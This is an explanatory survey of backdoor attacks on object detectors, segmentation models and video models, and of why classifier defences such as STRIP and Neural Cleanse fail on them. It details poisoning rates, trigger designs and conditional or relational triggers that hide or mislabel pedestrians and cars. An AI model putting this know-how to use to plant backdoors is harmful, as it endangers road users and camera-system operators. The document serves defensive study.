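# Backdoor defences for object detection, segmentation and video models

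## Backdoors, and what detectors, segmentation models and video models output

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a small printed pattern, an ordinary object such as a pair of sunglasses, or, in video, a change over time. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so the usual check of accuracy on held-out test data does not reveal the backdoor. Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a normally trained model. An adversarial alteration usually works on only one image, but a backdoor trigger works on many because the model has learned to respond to it.

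Most research on backdoors and most defences concern image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Driver-assistance systems and surveillance cameras depend more on models with richer output. Object detectors find and name each object in an image, segmentation models label every pixel, and video models perform detection, segmentation or classification over a sequence of frames.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

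The simplest example of a backdoor uses handwritten digits. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) took 50,000 training images of digits, stamped a small square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of them, and changed their labels to 7. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker has altered, was 1.2%. They then trained a network on the images in the ordinary way. It classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, compared with 98.62% for a network without the backdoor, and labelled 99.86% of stamped digits as 7, the attacker's target class.

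The training procedure needed no change. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which is a measure of error summed over the examples, and the stamped images count in that sum like any others. A stamped 4, a stamped 9 and a stamped 2 that all carry the label 7 have little in common except the square, so responding to the square is the easiest way for the network to match their labels. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly networks learn poisoned examples. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with nine different attacks. In every case the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and for six of the nine attacks the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two passes through the data.

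In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the images but leaves their labels correct, so a person who checks the labels against the images finds nothing wrong.

An attacker who runs the training has more options. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early study of the attack, considered a user who hires an outside company to train a model and checks only its accuracy on delivery. A dishonest trainer can add any images, change the learning settings or write the weights by hand. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, changed a detector's training loss by adding a penalty that grows without limit as the detector becomes more confident of the true class of an object carrying the trigger. They argue that this stronger attacker deserves attention because poisoned data alone often produced unreliable backdoors in their detectors, even at very high poisoning rates.

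Gu and colleagues backdoored a traffic-sign detector by poisoning its training data. The detector then misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker-sized trigger as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### What each model returns

A classifier returns one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the label. A detector returns a list whose length varies from image to image. Each entry holds a score for each class and four numbers that define a rectangular box.

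The raw list often contains hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes, and two filters shorten it. A score threshold removes every candidate whose best class score is below a set value, such as 0.5. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box until none are left to check. If three boxes with scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60 all sit on one pedestrian, only the 0.92 box is kept. Most detectors run non-maximum suppression separately for each class, so a "person" box and a "car" box on the same spot can both remain. Some newer detectors, including DINO, learn to produce one box per object and skip non-maximum suppression.

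A detector can also classify a region as background, meaning that it contains no object. Most detectors either have an explicit background class or, as Dunnett and colleagues point out, in effect treat a box with uniformly low class scores as background. An attacker can therefore hide an object just by lowering its scores. *ODPure* (2026) attributes the wider range of attacks on detectors, which can mislabel, hide or invent objects, to the fact that detectors both classify and locate objects.

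*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), the first study to set out a family of backdoor attacks on detectors, describes two detector designs. Two-stage detectors find regions of interest and then classify them, while one-stage detectors predict classes and box coordinates directly. Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector in the Post-it experiment, has one network that extracts features from the image, a second that uses those features to propose regions, and a third that classifies each region as a type of sign or "not a sign". The YOLO family is the best-known one-stage design. A defence that inspects the region-proposal part can't be used on a one-stage model, which doesn't have one.

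A segmentation model returns a probability distribution over classes for every pixel, and the most probable class at each pixel gives the final map. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels and 19 classes, the output is 262,144 distributions, or nearly five million numbers. The shape of the output is fixed, unlike a detector's, but the output doesn't represent objects as separate units, so a pedestrian appears only as a patch of neighbouring pixels that share a label.

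The outputs of video models vary more. An action-recognition model returns one probability distribution over actions, such as "opening a door", for a whole clip of perhaps 16 frames, so it resembles an image classifier with a longer input. Other video models return boxes or masks for each frame. A tracker also links these across frames, so that a pedestrian keeps the same identity number. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second, with five people in view, yields about 1,500 boxes. If a model combines information across frames, a trigger in one frame can affect the output for another.

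### Measuring accuracy and attack success

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two regions match. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. With an offset of 5 pixels, the IoU falls to 50/150, or 0.33. Under a common rule, a detection is correct when its class is right and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

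Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual accuracy score for detectors. For each class, the tester sorts the detections by score and works down the list, noting the precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under the precision-recall curve is the class's average precision. Suppose a test set has two dogs and the detector returns three "dog" boxes, and the first and third by score are correct. Precision is 1 when recall reaches one half and 2/3 when recall reaches 1, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83. If the average precision for "car" is 0.50, the mAP over the two classes is 0.67. Chan and colleagues compute mAP at an IoU of 0.5, while Dunnett and colleagues average it over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The second measure is stricter, so their figures are not comparable.

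Averaging over classes can also hide an attack. COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, has 80 object classes. If a backdoor made a detector miss every object in one class whose average precision is normally 0.60, mAP would fall by less than 0.01.

Segmentation has a similar score, mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the tester divides the number of pixels that belong to the class in both the prediction and the truth by the number that belong to it in at least one of them, then averages over classes. Suppose a 100-pixel image has 80 road pixels and 20 person pixels, and the model gets all the road right but labels half the person as road. The IoU is 10/20 for "person" and 80/90 for "road", so mIoU is 0.69, although 90% of the pixels are correct.

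Attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the attacker's intended effect occurs. If a tester puts the trigger on 200 stop signs and the detector reports 180 of them as speed-limit signs, the rate is 90%. A case may be an object, a pixel or a clip, depending on the task. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate for detection and segmentation loosely, as the fraction of triggered inputs that show the desired misbehaviour. Some papers use a different formula. For attacks where any wrong answer counts as success, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) takes one minus the ratio of triggered accuracy to clean accuracy, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% gives a rate of 75%.

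A high attack success rate can be misleading for detectors, because the model may still output the correct box alongside the false one. Dunnett and colleagues therefore add the true detection rate, the share of triggered objects still detected with their correct class. They tested Chan and colleagues' misclassification attack on FCOS, a one-stage detector, using COCO images. The detector reported the target class for 99.45% of triggered objects, but it also reported the correct class for 75.94% of triggered objects.

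### What the defender holds, and four defences for classifiers

A defender's options depend on their access to the training data and the model. A defender who has the training data and trains the model can look for poisoned examples or stop the model from learning them. One who has only a finished model, perhaps downloaded from a public repository, can examine its weights and change them. A user of an online service or a sealed device can only send inputs and read outputs. In all three situations, researchers usually assume the defender also has a small set of clean, correctly labelled images.

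Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% act on a finished model and 33% act during training. Their review also gives reason for some caution about the results below. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, both small and easy datasets. When the reviewers re-tested a representative set of defences on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only one suppressed the backdoors without severely reducing ordinary accuracy.

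Anti-Backdoor Learning, by Li and colleagues, is for a defender who holds the training data, and it exploits how quickly networks learn poisoned examples. For the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, the defender reverses the sign of the loss for any example whose loss drops below 0.5, which pushes it back up. The loss on clean examples stays near 0.5, but on many poisoned ones it still falls below that. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, and for the remaining 80 passes trains the network to do well on the rest and badly on that 1%. Most of the poisoned images stay in the training set, but they all depend on the same link between trigger and target class, so unlearning a few breaks it. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate over ten attacks fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The method worked less well against an attack that blends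 a faint second image over the whole picture, which still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time across three datasets.

Neural Cleanse works on a finished model. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut into the target class, so a much smaller change to an image should be enough to reach that class than any other. The defender runs a trigger inversion, an optimisation that searches for an input pattern that would set off a suspected backdoor, once for each class $t$:

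$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta)\big)+\lambda|m|$$

Here $x$ runs over clean images, $f$ is the model, $\Delta$ is the candidate pattern, and the mask $m$ sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model predicts $t$, and the term $\lambda|m|$ keeps the mask small. The search produces one candidate trigger per class. To find outliers, the defender calculates an index for each class by taking the distance of its mask size from the median mask size and dividing it by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. A class is suspect if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. All six backdoored models in the study scored above 3 and all the clean ones below 2, although in one face-recognition model the test also flagged 23 classes that were not backdoor targets. The search takes longer when there are more classes.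 For that model, which had 1,283 people as classes, the full search took 5.2 hours, and a version with early stopping took 1.3.

A defender who finds or suspects a backdoor may try to remove it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training briefly on clean data. Fine-tuning alone is unreliable. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored American traffic-sign model on clean Swedish signs, and the trigger still reduced the new model's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. This can happen because, as Liu and colleagues explain, neurons that respond only to the trigger are inactive on clean images, so training on clean images barely changes them.

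Their remedy, fine-pruning, starts by removing those neurons. The defender runs clean images through the network, records how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is, deletes neurons from least to most active until accuracy begins to drop, and then fine-tunes what is left. An attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in neurons that clean images also use, but fine-tuning changes those neurons too, which can weaken the backdoor. On a speech-recognition model, fine-tuning alone cut attack success from 77% to 43.5%, and fine-pruning cut it to 2%. Fine-pruning worked least well on the one detector they tested, a Faster R-CNN for traffic signs, where attack success fell from 99% to 29%. It has also been less effective against later attacks. In Li and colleagues' comparison, fine-pruning left average attack success rates of 75% to 94% across three datasets.

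STRIP needs only the model's output probabilities, so it suits a defender who can do no more than query, and it checks inputs while the model is in use. Gao and colleagues blend each incoming image with many other images and watch whether the answer changes. When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predictions varied. When the 8 carried the square, the answer was 7 every time. The measure is entropy, which is zero when all the probability sits on one class and highest when it is spread evenly. With $N$ blended copies, $M$ classes and $y_{n,i}$ as the probability of class $i$ for copy $n$, the score is

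$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

and a low $H$ marks a suspicious image. The defender sets the cut-off from clean images alone, for instance at the value below which 1% of them fall. At that setting 1.85% of the stamped digits escaped detection, and none of the triggered images did in the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign tests. The method depends on a trigger that overrides whatever else is in the picture. If the trigger works only on certain victim classes, the true classes whose predictions the attacker wants to change, Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears to be ineffective unless the defender already has triggered images to compare.

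## Listing what a backdoor can make each kind of model do

A defender needs to know what a backdoor might do before deciding how to look for it. In a detector or segmentation model, the damage may affect one object, every object of a class or the whole scene, and it may appear far from the trigger. The defender also needs to consider the attacker's access, because some of the attacks below require changing only a small share of the labels, while others require control of the whole training process.

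### Inventing, mislabelling and hiding objects

In *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues described four attacks on detectors. A generation attack makes the detector report an object at the trigger where there is none. For example, a small pattern on a motorway could make a self-driving car detect a person and brake. A regional misclassification attack changes the class of the object that carries the trigger, while a global misclassification attack uses a single trigger in the corner of the image to change the class of every object. A disappearance attack makes the detector miss the object that carries the trigger.

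They tested all four attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, using COCO and PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection of photographs with 20 object classes. "Person" was the target class in three of the attacks and the victim class in the disappearance attack.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 95–98% |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 59–88% |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 47–76% |
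| Disappearance | 20% | 55–80% |

Dunnett and colleagues later found that rates of this kind overstate some of the attacks, but the ranking makes sense because hiding an object is harder than inventing one. A detector can invent an object just by recognising the trigger, but to hide a person it has to learn that the trigger cancels the visible evidence of that person. Detectors without the backdoor missed fewer than 5% of the people who carried the patch, so the attack did not work simply by covering them up. Lowering the score threshold a little would not recover most of the missing people. Chan and colleagues counted a person as hidden once the score fell below 0.5, but more than 80% of the hidden boxes scored below 0.15.

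The disappearance attack also needs many examples of its victim class. When Chan and colleagues switched the victim class from people to sheep, which are much rarer in PASCAL VOC, the poisoning rate was only 1%, and the attack's success rate on Faster R-CNN fell from 67% to 37%. The other three attacks worked about as well with "sheep" as the target class. Moving the trigger to random positions made little difference to any attack they tried it on.

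Many users download a detector trained on a large dataset and then fine-tune it on their own data. Chan and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning their backdoored COCO detectors on clean PASCAL VOC images. The generation attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time and the disappearance attack 51% to 63% of the time, while both misclassification attacks fell below 20%. They attribute this drop to differences in how the two datasets define some classes. For example, a "tv" in PASCAL VOC may be a computer monitor, so the link from the trigger and the old "tv" features to "person" no longer holds. Users who fine-tune a downloaded detector therefore have more reason to test for invented and missing objects than for mislabelled ones.

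*Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that hides objects of any class, rather than of one victim class. The trigger is a white patch that covers 1% of an object's bounding box. The attacker alters 5% of the training data and has no influence over the training process. The altered labels look like ordinary omissions because annotators often miss objects in crowded images.

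On COCO, a backdoored Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 0.369 on clean images and 0.106 when the objects carried the patch. The patch lowered a clean Faster R-CNN's mAP only from 0.374 to 0.352. Two other backdoored detectors, Sparse R-CNN and TOOD, fell to 0.077 and 0.135. Luo and colleagues also filmed a pair of scissors and a mobile phone with a printed patch stuck on them, and the backdoored detector missed both. They tested only a few objects this way and did not measure a success rate.

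### Disabling the detector across the whole scene

Global misclassification is a scene-level attack because one trigger disturbs detections everywhere in the image, but the detector still finds the objects. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces two attacks that leave the detector almost useless while the trigger is in view. Sponge floods the output with false boxes, and Blinding makes the detector treat every region as background. The trigger takes up 1/64 of the image area and can be anywhere in it. The attacker has to control the training process but changes no labels, so auditing the training labels would not reveal the attack.

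On COCO, Faster R-CNN with the Sponge backdoor had an mAP of 0.358 on clean images and 0.004 on triggered ones. With the Blinding backdoor, its mAP fell from 0.360 to 0.066. YOLOv5's mAP on triggered images was 0.021 with Sponge and 0.085 with Blinding. Global misclassification in the same tests left both detectors with an mAP of about 0.14.

Sponge also slows the detector. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes with one another, so its running time grows quickly with the number of boxes, and the attack tends to produce small boxes that overlap too little for this step to discard. On a fast graphics card, an RTX 4090, YOLOv5 took 5.1 milliseconds to process an image normally and 114.3 milliseconds under attack. That is a drop from 196 frames a second to about 9, too slow to keep up with a vehicle camera that records 30. Zhang and colleagues summarise the slowdown as 7 to 10 times, but that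 average gives most weight to a slow processor. On the two graphics cards they tested, YOLOv5 slowed about 22-fold on COCO images. A defender should therefore measure a suspect detector's speed as well as its accuracy.

### Ordinary objects, and relations between objects, as triggers

Printed patterns make poor triggers outdoors. Zhang and colleagues filmed several patterns from five angles and at five distances between 1 and 5 metres. A chessboard pattern set off the backdoor in 93% of frames when it faced the camera, but in only 15% to 17% at the widest angles and an average of 35% across the distances. They then used a generative model to add basketballs of varying appearance to a detector's training images. A real basketball set off that detector's backdoor in 58% to 60% of frames at the widest angles and an average of 75% across the distances.

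*Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results for a disappearance attack that uses everyday objects as triggers to hide a person from the detector. The paper tests the attack on four detectors, including YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, with 19 videos of real scenes containing about 11,800 frames. The attack kept working as people moved, turned and changed distance, and under different lighting. In the paper's scenarios, the attacker either trains the model for the victim or supplies the pretrained model that the victim fine-tunes.

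A trigger can also be the position of one object relative to another. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person holding an umbrella overhead. Any person and any umbrella activate the backdoor when the top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box and the person's sides fall within the umbrella's width. The attacker changes the labels but not the images, so a defender who inspects the training images for strange patterns will find none.

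This attacker depends on what the dataset already contains. COCO has 1,779 training images with a suitable person and umbrella, out of 118,287, which gives a poisoning rate of 1.5%. The attack became unreliable below about 0.9%, so rarer arrangements would not work.

Zhao and colleagues recorded nine videos to test the backdoor on YOLOv3 and YOLOv8. With a steady pose and the person up to 17 metres away, the detectors reported a stop sign instead of the person, or missed the person, in about 99% of frames on average. When the person moved the umbrella within the permitted range, the average was 95% to 98%. One arrangement can also affect both objects at once. In one variant, the detectors reported the person as a stop sign and the umbrella as a boat. In another, they reported the person as a stop sign and missed the umbrella. These combined attacks had an average success rate of at least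 95%.

A relation between objects is a less precise trigger than a pattern. In frames where the umbrella was outside the permitted range, the backdoor still fired 0.5% to 3.9% of the time on average, and in one video YOLOv8 mislabelled the person in 11% of such frames. Most of these errors occurred when the boxes were close to the edge of the range. This gives the defender a small chance to detect the backdoor, because accidental firings cause odd errors in ordinary use. The tests involved only two people and two umbrellas, so the rates could differ in other settings.

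### Relabelling pixels at a distance from the trigger

Segmentation models use a pixel's surroundings to decide its class, since a grey patch beside a kerb is more likely to be road than sky. A trigger can therefore change the labels of pixels it does not cover. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) put a small cartoon picture, covering 0.6% of the image, on a wall, a pavement or some other object, and the backdoored model labelled all the cars as road. It labelled the rest of the scene as accurately as a clean model, with an mIoU of about 0.71.

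How far the effect reaches depends on the poisoned data. Lan and colleagues compared three versions using the DeepLabV3 model on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The figures below show the share of car pixels that the model labelled as road at a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Poisoned training images | Trigger 0–60 pixels from a car | Trigger 120–150 pixels away |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at random positions | 62% | 55% |
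| Trigger always close to a car | 82% | 46% |
| Random positions, plus random label changes elsewhere | 92% | 91% |

In the third and strongest version, the attacker also gives random wrong labels to 50,000 other pixels in each poisoned image, nearly a tenth of the pixels in a 512 by 1,024 image. This pushes the model to rely more on distant surroundings. It also makes this version the easiest to find in the training data, because someone who looked at the label maps would probably notice the speckle.

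The three versions were less successful outdoors. They relabelled 60% to 64% of the victim pixels over 265 video frames when the picture was printed on a large sheet and placed in real street scenes.

*ConSeg* (Abbasi, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses a motorcycle as the trigger, which is less conspicuous than a cartoon on a wall. The attack cuts motorcycles out of street images and pastes them into others, where they are labelled correctly. The victim class was riders in Cityscapes, with road as the target, and people in BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, with pavement as the target. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the models gave the target label to between 94% and nearly 100% of victim pixels across three datasets and six model configurations.

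The attack succeeds partly because the attacker also labels a few pixels inside the rider's region as car or pavement. Cars and pavements often appear next to roads, so the false "road" has neighbours that match what the model has learned about roads. This changes only about 20 pixels per image, far fewer than the random relabelling of Lan and colleagues.

The trigger did not have to match the one in training. Using other motorcycles, including some from a different dataset, changed the success rate by at most half a percentage point. When Abbasi and colleagues pasted the motorcycle onto surfaces where it had not appeared in training, success ranged from 89% on roads to 96% on buildings. Success stayed above 94% when they moved it by up to 293 pixels, although one of those distances had only two suitable test images. All of these motorcycles were pasted cut-outs, so the tests don't show how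 a real motorcycle in traffic would affect the model.

### Class pairs, single objects and conditional triggers

Most earlier segmentation attacks turned objects into background. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) filled in the other possibilities with a framework they call BADSEG. They divide classes into countable objects, such as cars and people, and background, such as road, sky and vegetation. "Background" here means real classes with their own labels, unlike the background of a detector. Victim and target can each be of either kind, which gives four types of attack:

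- **Object to object.** Cars become people. The model still sees that something is there but gets its nature wrong.
- **Object to background.** Cars become road, so the obstacle disappears from the map.
- **Background to object.** Empty road becomes a car, the equivalent of a generation attack.
- **Background to background.** Pavement becomes road, and a vehicle might treat it as a place to drive.

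The attacker in this study poisons part of the training data without seeing the victim's model. On BDD100K, across three models, attack success ranged from 91% to 94% for the first two types, 96% to 98% for background to object and 91% to 93% for background to background. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacks largely preserve accuracy on clean images. This is true of ConvNeXt-T, whose mIoU stayed within 0.01 of the clean model's 0.632, but too generous for PSPNet, whose mIoU fell from 0.589 to about 0.50 in three of the four attacks. A user who knew what accuracy to expect would notice that drop.

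The headline success rates also come from favourable class pairs. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of classes that the model represented similarly. With cars as the victim class, success exceeded 90% for almost any background class chosen as the target. With road as the target, success fell to 75% for people, 41% for riders and 1% for trains, which are rare in the dataset. Abbasi and colleagues had turned riders into road more than 94% of the time, but with a different dataset, trigger and set of altered labels. A defender cannot assume that a success rate from one setting holds in another, and should test the common classes first.

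The position and number of triggers matter only for some types of attack. A trigger meant to relabel a car as road worked best at the centre of the car, with 94% success, compared with 70% elsewhere in the image. A trigger meant to relabel a car as a person worked almost as well outside the car, with 90% success. Large background regions needed several triggers. One trigger relabelled 49% of the pavement pixels, and five relabelled 93%.

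An instance-level attack is harder to spot because it changes only the label of the object that carries the trigger, and other objects of the same class keep their correct labels. With one triggered car in the image, the success rate was 89% for changing the car's label to person and 91% for changing it to road. The attacked class must have countable objects, since road and sky have no separate instances to choose between.

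In a conditional attack, the trigger works only in a certain context. Zhang and colleagues designed a backdoor to fire only when a car is red and carries the trigger. The model should behave normally on a red car without the trigger or a blue car with it. Success ranged from 90% to 99%, depending on the effect and on how many poisoned examples met the condition. A defender who found the right trigger but tried it on a blue car would see nothing unusual.

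Three newer models built on transformers, the design behind large language models, were about as vulnerable as older ones, with attack success rates between 89% and 98%. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose model that returns the outline, or mask, of whatever object a user marks with a point or a box. SAM gives no class labels, so the backdoor changes the mask instead. It can distort the mask, erase it, or produce one where no object exists. Each of these effects succeeded about 91% of the time. Six existing defences failed to stop BADSEG reliably.

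### Triggers that extend over time

An attacker can choose when a trigger appears in a video as well as where. In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied each of five triggers from work on images to action-recognition models in two ways. A static trigger, such as a patch that stays in one corner, is identical in every frame. A dynamic trigger varies between frames, so the patch might jump to a new position in each one. Both worked nearly every time on UCF-101, a standard set of clips in 101 action classes. The patch succeeded on 99.6% of clips when static and on almost 100% when dynamic.

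One of the five triggers is a change to the image that people can rarely see. A mathematical transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture, and the attacker slightly strengthens one or two of them. Converting the result back to an ordinary image spreads the change thinly over many pixels. This trigger succeeded on 99.3% of clips, whether the waves were the same in each frame or different. An attacker can also apply a transform along the time axis to alter how each pixel's brightness rises and falls over the clip. Each frame then looks normal by itself, so a defence that examines frames one at a time has little to detect.

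Some faults that occur naturally in video can serve as triggers. Hammoud and colleagues used lag, motion blur and compression glitches, which a viewer would blame on a bad connection or a cheap camera. They also attacked models that use both picture and sound, and found that a trigger in only one was enough for a high success rate, so a defender who checks only the frames would miss a trigger in the soundtrack.

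Video also makes some triggers fail. Recognition models usually sample a limited number of frames from a clip and may crop them. A trigger in a single frame may fall between the samples, and one in the corner may be cropped out. Triggers can also be less effective on models that use optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves between frames. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, found that a trigger designed for the ordinary picture succeeded 69% of the time on a model that used only the picture, 15% on one that used only optical flow and 55% when the two were combined.

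A backdoor can make a video tracker lose the object it is following. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022), Li, Zhong and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the trigger appears in only one or a few frames. *BadVSFM* (2025) extends backdoors to promptable video segmentation, in which a user marks an object once and the model outlines it in later frames. *BadDreamer* (2026) extends them to video world models, which predict how a scene will develop. Because these models carry information from frame to frame, a defender should vary how long the trigger lasts in tests and keep checking the output after the trigger disappears.

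### Why two studies disagree about image attacks on video

Zhao and colleagues concluded that attacks designed for images are far less effective on video, but Hammoud and colleagues concluded that they are highly effective. Both studies put a fixed patch on clips from UCF-101 and trained an I3D model, but the attack succeeded 1.1% of the time in the first study and 99.6% in the second.

The attacks differed greatly in how much data they poisoned and in whether they changed the labels. Zhao and colleagues studied a clean-label attack, which adds the patch only to clips that really belong to the target class. The model can learn the label "applying eye make-up" from the make-up clip itself, so it is less likely to learn the patch. They poisoned 30% of the clips in that class, or 0.3% of the training data. Hammoud and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data, over 30 times as much, and changed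 the labels, so the patch was the easiest cue to learn, as with the stamped digits.

Zhao and colleagues' own results suggest that video is not the main obstacle. The same clean-label attack succeeded 47% of the time on videos from ten of the UCF-101 classes, but only 25% of the time on ten classes of high-resolution photographs. One likely reason it did better with ten video classes than with all 101 is that 30% of one class is about 3% of the data when there are ten classes of similar size, but only about 0.3% when there are 101.

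A small poisoning rate doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhao and colleagues also designed a flickering patch, computed from a clean model so that it already resembles the target class to the network. It succeeded 82% of the time under the same conditions where the ordinary patch succeeded 1.1% of the time, and still 68% of the time when they poisoned 0.1% of the training data. The attacker needs to know the victim model's architecture and have access to its training data.

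Neither study changed the labels and the poisoning rate separately, so their results don't show which mattered more. An attacker can backdoor a video model with a simple patch if nobody trustworthy has checked the labels. Checking them forces the attacker to use a more elaborate trigger, but the attack is still possible.

### The threats side by side

The table lists the effects by task. "Victim pixels" are all the pixels that belong to the victim class.

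| Task | Effect | Where the trigger sits | Where the damage appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Invented object | Anywhere in the image | At the trigger |
| Detection | Wrong class, one object | On the object | On that object |
| Detection | Wrong class, all objects | One place in the image, often a corner | On every object |
| Detection | Missing object, of one class or any class | On the object, or worn by a person | On that object |
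| Detection | Flood of false boxes (Sponge) | Anywhere in the image | Across the image, and in processing time |
| Detection | All objects missing (Blinding) | Anywhere in the image | Across the image |
| Detection | Wrong class or missing object, set off by a relation | In the relative position of two objects | On one of the two objects or both |
| Segmentation | Victim class relabelled from a distance | On another object, or as an added object such as a motorcycle | On the victim pixels |
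| Segmentation | Background relabelled as an object or as other background | One or more places in the image | On the victim pixels |
| Segmentation | One object relabelled (instance-level) | On that object | On that object only |
| Segmentation | Object relabelled under a condition | On an object with the right attribute, such as a red car | On that object |
| Segmentation with SAM | Mask distorted, erased or invented | In the image | In the mask the user asked for, or where no object exists |
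| Action recognition | Wrong action | In every frame, in changes between frames, or in the sound | On the label of the whole clip |
| Tracking | Lost object | In one or a few frames | In those frames and later ones |

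## Why defences built for image classifiers break on these models

Neural Cleanse, STRIP, fine-pruning and Anti-Backdoor Learning each rely on an assumption that holds for image classifiers but often fails for models with richer output. Defenders still use them because they have few alternatives. Brosch and Maag (2026) report in *RePAIR* that most defences for segmentation models derive from image classification and that few are designed specifically for segmentation.

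### One label per input

STRIP tracks a classifier's single prediction as the defender blends an image with others. A detector predicts many boxes, so the defender must first match the boxes in the blended image to those in the original. Blending also adds real objects. If the defender blends a street scene with a photograph of a car park, the detector may correctly detect several new cars, some of which may overlap the pedestrian whose label the defender wanted to track.

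STRIP's entropy score also suits some detectors poorly because it assumes class probabilities that sum to one. Faster R-CNN supplies these for each box, but FCOS, YOLO and DINO score every class independently, so one box can score 0.9 for "speed limit" and 0.8 for "stop sign". Rescaling these scores to sum to one gives 0.53 and 0.47. That looks like an uncertain prediction, which STRIP treats as a sign of a clean image.

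Trigger inversion is difficult to apply to a detector's final output. Neural Cleanse improves its candidate trigger by calculating how a small change to each pixel would change the loss. But a detector's last step uses a score threshold and non-maximum suppression to keep or discard each box, so most small changes to the image leave the final list unchanged and don't show how to improve the trigger. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues) therefore uses the raw candidate boxes, before any filtering. Small changes then have a measurable effect, but the defender has far more output to process. SSD, a one-stage detector, produces 8,732 candidates for an image of 300 by 300 pixels, while a COCO photograph contains about eight objects on average.

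### How many searches a scan needs

Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, so a detector trained on COCO's 80 classes needs 80 searches. These are enough if the trigger pushes every input into the target class. If the backdoor affects only one victim class, the defender has to search each ordered pair of victim and target, because "person to dog" and "dog to person" are different backdoors. With 80 classes there are 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs, and doubling the number of classes roughly quadruples the number of searches. Counting background as an extra class adds 80 pairs for disappearance and 80 for generation, for a total of 6,480. A segmentation model for the 19 classes of Cityscapes has 19 × 18 = 342 pairs.

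These counts leave out position. The trigger may have to sit on or near a particular object, and the false box may appear somewhere else. Cheng and colleagues calculate that an image of 300 by 300 pixels contains about two billion possible rectangles. Even if the defender considers only SSD's 8,732 candidate boxes as locations for the trigger and its effect, 80 target classes still give about six billion combinations. No scanner can try them all, so any practical one must estimate which classes and positions are worth searching.

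Scanning every pair of classes for a backdoor takes too long to be practical for many detectors. In *Django*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues ran an adapted Neural Cleanse on a shortlist of suspicious class pairs, about 93 per COCO model on average. Scanning an SSD model took 2,119 seconds, or about 23 seconds per pair. At that rate, scanning all 6,320 pairs would take 40 hours. Cheng and colleagues give a similar figure of 50 hours per model for several older scanners, in a competition round that allowed ten minutes.

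### Harm without a wrong label

The search in Neural Cleanse needs a target class, and a disappearance attack has none among the 80 object classes. Faster R-CNN and SSD have an explicit background class that the defender can use as the target. Detectors that score each class independently have no background score, so the defender has to write a different loss that pushes every class score below the detection threshold. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, point out that many repair methods for classifiers have the same problem. These methods create altered images that draw out the backdoor's wrong label, but a disappearance attack produces no label.

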